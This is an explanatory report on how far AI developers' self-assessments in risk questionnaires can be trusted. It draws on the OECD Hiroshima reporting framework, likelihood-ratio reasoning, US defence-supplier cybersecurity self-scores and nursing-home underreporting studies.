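# How reliable are AI developers' self-assessments in risk questionnaires and frameworks?

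## What developers are asked to assess, and what makes an answer informative

A risk questionnaire is a set of questions about how an AI developer builds, tests and protects its systems. The developer fills it in for a customer, a regulator, an investor or the general public. Governments and researchers have written many of these questionnaires, and developers also publish their own documents describing their tests and what they will do about the dangers they find. Nearly all of this is self-assessment, meaning that the developer judges its own controls, risks or compliance and reports that judgement to someone else.

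Suppose a hospital's procurement officer receives a questionnaire in which a developer has answered yes to almost every question. The officer cannot inspect the developer's data centre or read its access logs. How informative the answers are depends largely on how a developer without the safeguards would have answered, which the officer cannot learn from the form.

Most of the rows concern controls. A control is a specific safeguard that either operates or does not. For example, software that lets only forty named employees copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would want) is a control. A policy that access should be "appropriate" is not yet a control. An assessment is first-party when a developer examines its own controls, and third-party when a body independent of both the developer and its customer does so. An attestation is a signed statement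 that a self-assessment is true. It can carry legal liability, but the assessment is still first-party because signing it adds no independent check. A maturity score is a number or level that summarises how fully an organisation has put its controls in place, such as the scores that US defence suppliers give their own cybersecurity.

### Checklists, question banks and maturity models

The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, which reached its current form in February 2026 after a public consultation, is a simple questionnaire. It covers ten topics, from the company's record of its AI systems to how it handles complaints, and most answers are yes or no, or a choice between all, some and none. Question 5.1 is typical: "Do you conduct risk assessments of the AI systems you develop and use?" The options are yes for all, yes for some, and not for any. The form has no space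 for evidence.

Some of the questions have answers that are clearly true or false, such as whether a company reviews its AI policy at least twice a year, once a year or less often. Others let the respondent set the standard. Question 8.1 begins "Do you implement appropriate security measures", and few companies would judge their own measures inappropriate. Question 9.5 is about responding to concerns in a timely manner. The note beside it describes timeliness as subjective and suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb, so a company that takes nine days can still honestly answer yes. Question 8.5 sets too high a standard. A yes means that the company has made sure third parties cannot interfere with any of its AI systems or their data, which a careful security engineer would hesitate to claim about any system. These questions are fine as prompts for a small company reviewing its own habits, but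 the answers are much less informative to a buyer.

Question banks are larger collections from which an assessor picks. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes one from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The CSIRO team took 382 questions from five existing frameworks, merged the overlapping ones, added others to match the EU's AI Act and an international management standard, and ended with 245. Nobody has to answer them all. For interviews with 28 companies, the team chose five to ten. The questions come at three levels of detail. An executive might be asked "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?", a manager whether the team designed for interpretability from the start, and an engineer whether the team looked for the simplest model that would do the job.

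The question bank also includes "Do you establish mechanisms that facilitate the system's auditability?", to which a company with a single log file could answer yes. Lee and colleagues warn that yes/no questions can foster a "checkbox mentality" and low-quality paperwork, and they want evidence with the answers. They also treat the answers to detailed questions as a rough measure of the answers to general ones. This is useful because an executive's yes is less credible when engineers answer no to three of the related detailed questions.

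A maturity model uses grades instead of yes-or-no answers. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is a voluntary catalogue of good practice under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage), and NIST included no method for grading a company against it. The paper turns the framework into 60 statements, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". An evaluator scores each statement from 1 to 5 by rating three things as low, medium or high: how much of the relevant NIST guidance the activity covers, how robust it is (for example, whether it is regular, systematic and properly funded), and how wide a range of people contribute to it. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high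 as three. A total of nine points gives a score of 5, eight a 4, six or seven a 3, four or five a 2, and three a 1.

That sum hides differences between companies. A company that covers every security topic and consults widely, but acts only after something has gone wrong, gets seven points and a score of 3, the same score as a company that is middling on all three counts and gets six points. A buyer worried about break-ins would want to know which of the two it was dealing with, and the next step, in which evaluators average the statements into one figure per heading, obscures the difference further. Dotan and colleagues want evidence and a reason beside every score, and these are probably more useful than the score itself. They expect "vast variations in evaluator behaviors" under the current guidelines, and they accept that a model which grades processes and not results leaves room for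 ethics washing, or looking responsible without being so.

Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's uses, tests, limits and risks (a system card is a longer version). They also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find any. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish these frameworks.

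### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Several of the leading developers have answered the same public questionnaire, which is based on a G7 code of conduct. The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in May 2023, and by December they had a voluntary code with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, then wrote the questionnaire as a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code. It launched the framework in February 2025 and publishes every report in full.

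*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. The organisations that reported included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees. The framework's first version had 39 questions, most of them with an open text field and no length limit. The study lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60.

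Page counts are a poor guide to substance, since a third of the respondents relied heavily on links to other documents. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less and pointed readers to material they had already published. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark result. This was partly because many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without giving details.

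The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and its public register shows four more in November. Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic have all reported, although Anthropic was not on the list of pledges. Only about twenty of the organisations that pledged had reported by the end of November, and Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis, so some of them may just be late.

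The most visible change in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is the tick-box. In the first version, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, developers explained in their own words how they protect their most valuable secrets, for instance by limiting access to unreleased model weights. Version 2.0 covers the same subject with a list of boxes. One reads "Store model weights, datasets, and algorithms in secure, access-controlled environments". Others cover access by role, logs of who has opened what, confidentiality agreements, and specialised security hardware "where feasible". A question about whether the organisation has an insider threat detection programme has become four boxes, from vetting recruits to monitoring for suspicious access. Some free text is still required. The security section ends with a compulsory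 description of the main measures, and many of the other lists are followed by a compulsory text field.

Checkboxes make the answers easier to count, but it is doubtful that they make them more believable. A list shows respondents what a good answer looks like, and ticking a box takes no effort, whereas someone who writes a paragraph about the security of model weights has to commit to details that a former employee or a later break-in could contradict. However, free text let companies avoid addressing a subject directly, and they must now either claim a specific item, such as access logging, or leave it unticked.

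A blank box in the list of security controls for model weights is ambiguous. It may mean that the developer lacks the control, or only that it chose to describe its security in prose, because the list has no box for "none of these" and the instructions let respondents skip the security lists and describe their general approach under "Other". The question about AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, is clearer because it includes a box for "Not currently implemented".

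The OECD does not check whether developers' answers are true. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Respondents must attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may privately request supporting material. It may also remove an organisation whose report proves inaccurate or whose conduct does not match it, but someone else would have to find the inaccuracies because staff do not look for them.

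Caveats of this kind are often dropped when others cite the answers. In September 2025 the OECD announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", relying only on the developers' own first reports. Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi are more careful in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from December 2026. Of the 26 organisations they count that build or deploy agents, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and surrounding systems as well as the model. Because these figures count what organisations say, the drop from 20 to eight could reflect what they do or only how much they chose to write.

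Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report show which parts an independent reviewer has audited, who the reviewer was, when the audit took place, and what it found. Companies that have already gathered evidence for the EU's AI rules may be able to reuse some of it. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, writing in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 touch on requirements in the EU rules, although the match was strong or partial for only 58% of those.

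### Error, misstatement and omission

A developer may tick the box for keeping its weights in an access-controlled environment when the control is not working. This could be an honest error, since compliance staff do not usually run the servers and the person who filled in the form may not have been told that a dozen departed contractors still have accounts. It would be strategic misstatement if that person knew about the accounts and ticked the box anyway because a contract depended on it.

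Omission is harder to catch because every sentence in the report can be true. For example, a developer might describe the access rules on its main servers accurately and at length but not mention that a research cluster with a copy of the same weights is exempt.

A developer that attests to an answer "to the best of our knowledge" breaks its word if it knows the answer is false, but not if it is honestly mistaken. The developer that left out the research cluster can argue that it signed nothing untrue. A gap also doesn't prove concealment. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services firm, marked several sections of its Hiroshima report as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Companies also write for particular readers. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19 respondents, which identified five different audiences. A report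 written for G7 officials may well leave out information that a hospital needs.

### What a yes is worth

For the person reading the form, error and dishonesty come to the same thing at first, a yes where there is no control. What the reader needs to know is how often that happens, compared with how often a developer that does have the control says yes. The comparison is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(yes | control exists) ÷ P(yes | control does not exist)

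An informative answer is one that is much more likely if the control exists than if it does not, so that a yes has a ratio well above 1. At exactly 1, developers with the control and developers without it say yes equally often, and the reader has learned nothing. To apply the ratio, the reader starts from the odds that the control exists, as they stood before seeing the answer, and multiplies:

odds after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

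In an invented example, 100 of 200 developers have a certain control. Of those that have it, 95 say yes when asked. Of those that lack it, 70 also say yes, some from confusion and some on purpose. That makes 165 yeses, of which 95 (58%) are true. Without the questionnaire, a buyer would have put the chance that a developer has the control at 50%, so a yes raises that estimate by eight percentage points. If the buyer demands evidence, and this cuts the false yeses from 70 to 20, then 95 of 115 yeses are true, and a yes means an 83% chance that the control exists.

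The improvement comes entirely from stopping developers that lack the control from claiming it. Evidence therefore helps only to the extent that it is hard to produce without the control. A developer can write an access policy in an afternoon, but a month of server logs showing who opened the weights is much harder to fabricate. A drawback is that some developers that have the control will keep poor records and fail to prove it. The table adds an illustrative case of each kind, again for a control that half of developers have.

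| What the buyer asks for | Yes, if the control exists | Yes, if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the control after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| A policy document | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Evidence that is hard to fake | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 83% |
| The same, where some honest developers lack records | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |

When a few truthful "yes" answers are lost because developers can't find their records, the remaining "yes" answers are still nearly as informative. The loss is hard on those developers, though, so a buyer might reasonably give them a second chance to find the records.

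A no to the plain question is much more informative than a yes. Five developers with the control say no, and so do 30 without it, so a no lowers the chance that the control exists from 50% to 14%. On these figures, a buyer who doesn't have time to read the whole form should read the noes first, and perhaps the rows where the respondent wrote "partly".

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one developer in ten has the control, as might be true of some expensive security measure, a plain yes raises the chance that a developer has it from 10% to 13%, and a yes with good evidence raises it to about 35%. Even with the better questionnaire, the control is still more likely to be missing than in place. This is a problem because the rare and expensive controls are often the ones a buyer most wants to know about.

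Asking more questions of the same quality helps little. If ten questions about one control each had a ratio of 1.4 and the answers were independent, ten yeses would raise the chance from 50% to above 95%. But the answers are not independent, because the same person usually gives all ten with the same misunderstanding or the same contract in mind. Whatever produced the first false yes will probably produce the other nine. In the extreme case, the last nine answers add nothing, and the chance stays at 58%, where it was after the first yes.

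This result depends on the rate of false yeses, and the 70% is made up. To find the real figure, someone has to collect the answers first and then check the controls.

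## How self-scores compared with inspections among US defence suppliers

Since November 2020, the US Defense Department has collected scored self-assessments from its suppliers, and it later inspected some of those companies. This is the closest precedent for a scored questionnaire about AI controls. Suppliers report who can log in to their systems, what activity they record and how quickly they repair known flaws, which covers much of what a buyer would ask an AI developer about the security of its model weights.

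Some US defence suppliers hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data about military equipment. They must put in place 110 controls from the NIST standard SP 800-171, and their contracts set a deadline of the end of 2017. For the first three years, the Defense Department mostly took suppliers' word that they had complied. It then began asking them to score their own compliance.

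### How the score works

A supplier starts with 110 points and loses some for each control it has not fully put in place. The deduction depends on how much harm the gap could do.

| What the gap could lead to | Points lost per control | Number of controls | Most a supplier can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious break-in, or theft of protected information | 5 | 44 | 220 |
| A specific and confined effect on security | 3 | 14 | 42 |
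| A limited or indirect effect | 1 | 51 | 51 |

The deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. The table covers 109 controls. The remaining control is a written security plan, which describes the supplier's systems and how they meet each requirement. It has no points value because an assessor cannot score a supplier that has no plan.

Suppliers usually get no credit for partly implementing a control. The exceptions are encryption and multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides a password), where partial work can reduce the deduction from five points to three. On other controls, a supplier that has done the work on nine of its ten servers loses as many points as one that has done none. A supplier that lacks 22 of the five-point controls scores zero, even if it has the other 88 controls. The total also doesn't show which controls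 are missing, since a score of 104 could mean six minor gaps, or one serious gap and one minor one.

The department calls a supplier's own score a Basic assessment and officially places low confidence in it because the supplier produced it. In a Medium assessment, government assessors review the supplier's documents and question its staff. In a High assessment, they also examine the controls in operation.

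### MORSECORP and LOGZONE

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 on 21 January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company, MORSECORP hired a cybersecurity consultant in May 2022, who put the score at −142 on 27 July. The consultant deducted 252 of the possible 313 points, compared with the six MORSECORP had deducted, and found that only about 22% of the controls were fully in place.

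Some of that gap came from paperwork. Of the 72 plans the consultant proposed for closing it, 28 involved only documents, 13 only technical work, and 31 both. Some safeguards may therefore have been working without the records to prove it. But 44 plans needed technical work, even though the company had reported a nearly perfect score.

It is unclear whether the 104 began as an honest mistake. MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls between January 2018 and February 2023, but it did not admit to knowing this when it submitted the score. It has less excuse for leaving the 104 in the government's database for almost eleven months after receiving the consultant's figure. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, as the Justice Department noted in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The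 new score, also from a third party, was 57. It rose to 82 that October and to 110 in May 2024.

The government learned of the gap from MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich. He alleged that he found obvious violations within weeks of starting the job and that senior executives repeatedly disregarded warnings about them, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). Berich sued in January 2023 under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment to the government. The company paid $4.6 million to settle over the false score. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025) notes that the settlement does not mention any break-in.

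LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama with two Navy contracts, reported a perfect score of 110 on 13 October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 on 2 February 2024, which is 280 points lower on a scale that spans 313. Both dates come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE, signed in June 2026. *Not So Perfect* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Arnold & Porter, puts the inspection "less than four months" after the self-score, although the dates it gives are more than two years apart.

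LOGZONE's security could have worsened during the longer interval, after an accurate score, but it is hard to believe that it worsened by 280 points. The Justice Department also contends that controls were missing from May 2021, five months before the perfect score, until March 2025, a year after the inspection. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144. The case ended without a finding of liability, and the department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the claims as allegations only.

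LOGZONE's −170 came from a Medium assessment. The assessors could tell from the company's documents and its staff's answers that its self-score was wrong, without testing its servers. This is encouraging for anyone checking an AI developer's answers on a small budget. But because the assessors relied on this evidence, the −170, like MORSECORP's −142, may include deductions for safeguards that the company had but could not document.

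Vague questions cannot explain gaps of this size, because a companion document to the NIST standard breaks the 110 controls into 320 points for an assessor to check. The AI questionnaires in the previous section are far less detailed.

### How typical the gaps are

Prosecutors have no reason to pursue a supplier whose score is accurate, so these two cases cannot show how common false scores are. Measuring that requires inspecting suppliers that nobody already suspected.

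For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors that held contracts worth at least $1 million. It dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they had no protected information, or they kept that information on government systems. The other nine all had contracts that required the security controls, but auditors found deficiencies at every one, including weak passwords, known flaws left unrepaired and unprotected removable drives.

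The nine-out-of-nine result does not carry over to the other 12,000, because the auditors did not choose the 26 by a statistical method. They were also looking for any deficiency, and a supplier with one minor gap would still deserve a score of 109. The audit came before the scores, so it tested whether suppliers had kept a promise in their contracts, not whether they had reported their scores accurately.

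*Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023) summarizes five audits from 2018 to 2023, covering 29 contractors. One audit, on the protection of the department's AI data and technology, assessed two contractors. In four audits, contractors did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and in four they did not find or fix network flaws promptly. The report counts weaknesses by audit, not by contractor, so it does not show how many of the 29 contractors had each weakness.

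All five audits found that contracting officials had no process for verifying that suppliers complied with the requirements examined. After auditing ten universities and research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) recommended that officials order more assessments. The department's head of contracting policy disagreed, saying this would require new rules and new negotiations and impose a substantial burden. The auditors replied that officials already had the authority to order them.

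The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), which inspected LOGZONE, would be the best source for a base rate. A Department of Defense (2024) rule on supplier cybersecurity says that the centre had assessed 357 organisations by late 2024, including the largest contractors. If the department published those results next to the organisations' own scores, readers could calculate the rate of false answers, which the previous section had to make up. Where the rule describes the centre's work, it gives the number of organisations assessed but not their scores.

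Even those results would need careful interpretation, because DIBCAC gives priority to suppliers on critical programmes and those facing particular threats, and it usually schedules inspections three to six months ahead. Suppliers can fix a lot in that time, so the inspections probably make them look better than they were when they scored themselves.

Two private sources provide limited further evidence. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* reports that none of the contractors assessed was fully compliant, though they knew about the requirements and were motivated to meet them. More recently, MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported on a 2026 study in which 63% of contractors with a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all of them had paid for outside help to prepare.

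A company would rarely pay for an assessment it expected to fail. If most of these contractors believed they were ready, more than a third were wrong, even with professional help. This is the closest figure to a base rate in this material, but it relies on contractors' own recollections. It also excludes contractors who did not feel ready to book an assessment, who may well have been further from compliance, though some of them would have reported that on a self-assessment form.

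### What suppliers report about their own scores

Many suppliers report bad scores. In a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors, the average self-assessed score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). The average was negative in every year of the survey before 2025, as Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* also notes. Merrill Research ran the survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to these contractors and so benefits if they feel unprepared.

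A supplier with the average score of +51 lost 59 points, which could mean it reported missing eleven of the most serious controls and four minor ones. So not every supplier claimed a perfect score like LOGZONE's. A low score is also more believable than a high one, because a supplier gains nothing by understating its security.

Until recently, however, suppliers had little to lose by honestly reporting a low score. A supplier needed a score on file to win a contract, but the score did not have to be good. If it was below 110, the supplier also needed a plan for closing the gaps. That began to change on 10 November 2025, when the department started writing a minimum score into new contracts. A supplier now has to meet all 110 controls, or score at least 88 points and promise to fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. The average score rose by 18 points between the surveys before and after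 that date. The survey cannot separate two possible reasons for the rise. Suppliers may have improved their security to meet the new requirement, and they had been spending more on it. They may also have scored themselves more generously once a low score could lose them a contract.

Suppliers became less confident in their scores over the same period. The share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. A plausible reason is that many companies were checking their answers properly for the first time, because independent assessments were due to begin in November 2026. Only 1% thought they were completely prepared for an assessment. A third thought they were at least 80% prepared (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

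By contrast, a 2026 survey by another vendor, Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive files, found that 96% of contractors were confident their score would hold up under review, as MeriTalk reported. Only 60% had a current score on file, so more than a third were confident about a score they had not submitted or had let lapse. Among the companies with the weakest compliance, 80% were still confident, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*.

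The surveys worded the question differently, and "confident" implies less certainty than "very confident". Kiteworks also ran its survey after the department had cancelled the independent assessments, when suppliers had less reason to worry about a review. Neither survey checked any scores. Together they suggest that a supplier's confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of its self-score, which matters for AI questionnaires that ask developers how sure they are of an answer.

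The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits the firms that assess defence suppliers, has to meet the same 110 controls as those suppliers. The Cyber AB (2026) told the department in August that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a practice assessment and then a government one provided. It blamed a conflict of interest. The IT and security staff who fill in the form are reporting on their own work, and their bosses may read every gap as a failing. The Cyber AB's business depends on outside assessment, so the admission also serves its interests. But the same conflict exists at any company, including an AI developer, where the security team answers the security questions.

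### Third-party assessment and its suspension

In 2019 the US Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme meant to replace suppliers' self-scores with verification. It finished the rules in 2024, after a long argument with industry over cost and complexity.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the three levels of CMMC. At Level 1, which covers the least sensitive information, suppliers assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 controls. Some suppliers may still assess themselves at this level, but those with defence-related information must hire an accredited firm to assess them every three years. At Level 3, suppliers must meet 24 further requirements, and the government inspects them.

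The department planned to introduce the levels in phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 with only self-assessments. Phase 2 would have brought in the accredited firms on 10 November 2026, followed by government inspections for Level 3 in 2027 and full coverage in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

On 13 July 2026, four months before the outside assessments were due, the department, now called the Department of War, suspended Phase 2. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says that "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" drive innovative companies out of defence work. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026) reports that the memorandum behind the decision also cites a severe shortage of assessors and complex timelines. Suppliers must still have the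 110 controls, but for now the department relies on their self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

There were too few firms accredited to do the outside assessments. About 76,000 businesses would need one, at $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to estimates from the programme's rule cited in Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. The Cyber AB counted just over 110 accredited firms in August 2026. To assess every business once every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 230 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. By that August, about 2,000 suppliers had earned a certificate. The Cyber AB expected capacity to catch up by the end of 2028, but GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan in case it did not.

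The cost argument against outside assessment is weaker than it looks. The US Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, which Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) names as a key reason for the suspension. That is five times the rule's estimate for the assessment. Much of the difference is probably the cost of implementing and documenting controls that suppliers have been required to have since 2017, whether or not anyone checks. If so, some of the apparent cost of verification is the cost of complying with rules that companies had already said they followed. Anyone designing a similar scheme for AI developers should estimate the costs of verification and compliance separately.

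The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for industry comments, and over half favoured the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most responses came from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October.

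Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants a reformed programme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. Her criticism is fair, because a certificate lasts three years and a supplier's systems can change within weeks. But it applies equally to the self-assessments still in force at Level 2, which suppliers also carry out only once every three years.

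## How self-reports compared with measurements in pollution, health care and app privacy

Defence suppliers' inspection results are mostly unpublished, but researchers in other industries have checked self-reports against a second record of the same events. For example, when a hospital treats a nursing home resident for a broken hip, it bills an insurer. The bill is evidence that the resident fell, whether or not the nursing home reported the fall.

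### Falls in nursing homes

Staff at US nursing homes regularly fill in a standard assessment of each resident, which includes the number of falls that caused a major injury, such as a broken bone. The federal government uses the answers to rate the homes on a public website, and inspectors check only a sample of the assessments.

*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) compared nursing homes' answers with hospital bills sent to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, from 2011 to 2015. To ensure that the homes knew about the falls, the researchers counted only residents who entered hospital within a day of leaving the home and returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital. They found 150,828 falls with a major injury, of which the homes had reported 57.5%.

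Homes left serious falls off the form 42.5% of the time. This is a measured rate of false reassurance, unlike the invented 70% in the first section. Even if homes never reported a fall that didn't happen, a clean form would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.425, or about 2.4.

The form also asks about falls before the resident moved in, which nobody would blame on the home. Comparing the answers to the two questions helps to distinguish homes that didn't know about a fall from homes that were reluctant to report it. All the falls in the table caused a major injury and a hospital stay. The 41% and 77% combine the rates that Sanghavi and colleagues give for different groups of residents.

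| What the form asks about | Share of falls that homes reported |
|---|---|
| Any fall in the month before moving in | 94% |
| Any fall two to six months before moving in | 41% |
| Any fall while living in the home | 77% |
| A fall with a major injury while living in the home | 57.5% |

Homes missed most of the older falls, probably because staff had to learn about them from families and old medical records. But they were less likely to report a fall in their own building than one from the month before the resident arrived, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Homes may underreport the falls they could be blamed for. Staff may also do the paperwork more carefully when a resident arrives than when one leaves for hospital.

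The drop from 77% to 57.5% comes from falls that homes reported without recording a major injury. Staff may have filled in the form before they knew the hospital's diagnosis, although they had 14 days to submit it and could correct it afterwards. Or they may have played down the injury to protect the home's rating. It is impossible to tell which from the bills. The bills cover only falls that put someone in hospital, so the 57.5% does not apply to lesser injuries. The researchers did not check whether homes had reported falls that never happened.

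The US health department's internal watchdog (HHS OIG) repeated the comparison for the year to June 2023. Its report *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that homes had left out 18,369 of 42,236 such falls, almost the same share as a decade earlier. Agencies that look after people in their own homes left out more than half, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*.

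Homes with the lowest published fall rates (up to 2% of residents) had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital bills, compared with about a third for homes with the highest rates (5% or more). Leaving out falls lowers the published rate, which explains some of this difference. As a result, a family looking for the home with the fewest falls may well choose one that underreports them. HHS OIG describes a home in New York that reported three of its 13 serious falls. It had five stars and a published rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

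Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, found a similar pattern across 13,179 nursing homes. They compared homes that had reported less than half of their serious falls with homes that had reported more than 80%. Long-stay residents went to hospital after a fall at nearly the same rate in both groups (1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents), but the published fall rates were 2.6% for the homes that reported less and 3.7% for those that reported more. The homes that reported less also had a slightly higher average rating for quality of care, which is based largely on self-reported data, but lower ratings for staffing and inspections, which rely on such data less.

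An accurate answer to one question did not guarantee an accurate answer to another. In states where nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their severe pressure ulcers. These are state averages, so they cannot show how any single home behaved, but they are a reason not to judge a whole questionnaire by one accurate answer.

HHS OIG recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare make the reports more accurate. The agency agreed and plans to also use hospital bills to calculate fall rates. HHS OIG still lists the recommendations as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027.

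### Staffing before and after payroll records

Nursing homes also used to report their own staffing levels for the public ratings. The figures covered the two weeks before an inspection, and the government rarely audited them. In April 2018, the government began calculating the ratings from daily payroll records instead.

Kaiser Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared the staffing that more than 14,000 nursing homes had reported with their payroll records. Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll records, with an average decrease of 12%. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) studied 15,399 homes over a year and also found that 70% had reported more staff than their payrolls showed. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reported that the discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run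 ones.

The nursing home industry objected to the comparison, and a trade association's vice president likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The objection has some merit, because the two methods cover different periods and count hours by different rules, and payroll records can miss the extra hours of salaried staff. However, about four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour, so these missing hours are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

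Grabowski gave two reasons for the lower staffing figures in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019): they came from payroll records rather than the homes' own accounts, and homes had more staff than usual around inspections. Daily records show staffing rising for about two weeks around the inspectors' visit and then returning to normal. A home could therefore have counted its staff correctly and still given a false impression of an ordinary week. An AI developer could likewise give a false impression of its usual security by tightening access to its model weights shortly before an assessment.

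Payroll records also showed problems that a two-week average would hide. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of nursing homes had at least one day with no registered nurse at work. The government said it would lower the rating of any home with seven or more such days. But it still awarded stars by comparing homes with each other, so many kept their stars even though their staffing figures had fallen.

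The homes still submit the payroll data themselves, and HHS OIG describes it as self-reported. But the new system uses "payroll and other auditable data", according to *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019). A home that reported a nonexistent nurse would now also have to falsify records of her shifts and pay.

### Hospitals' scores for safe practices

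AI questionnaires mostly cover controls rather than events such as falls. The nearest precedent in health care is a survey by the Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that represents large employers who buy health insurance for their staff. Since 2004, Leapfrog has asked hospitals which safety practices from a list they have adopted. It turns the answers into a score, much like a self-assessed maturity score, and publishes the results.

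Hospitals with higher scores on the 2006 survey did not have lower in-hospital death rates, according to a study by Leslie Kernisan and colleagues described in Medical Xpress' *Higher hospital safety rating not associated with lower risk of in-hospital death* (2009). Of the 1,075 urban hospitals that completed the survey, the researchers could find 155 in a national database of hospital stays, with about 1.8 million discharges in total. They divided these hospitals into four groups by score and adjusted the death rates for differences between patients and hospitals. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%. *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery* (Qian, Lustik and colleagues, 2011) also found no link between the total score and deaths after major surgery.

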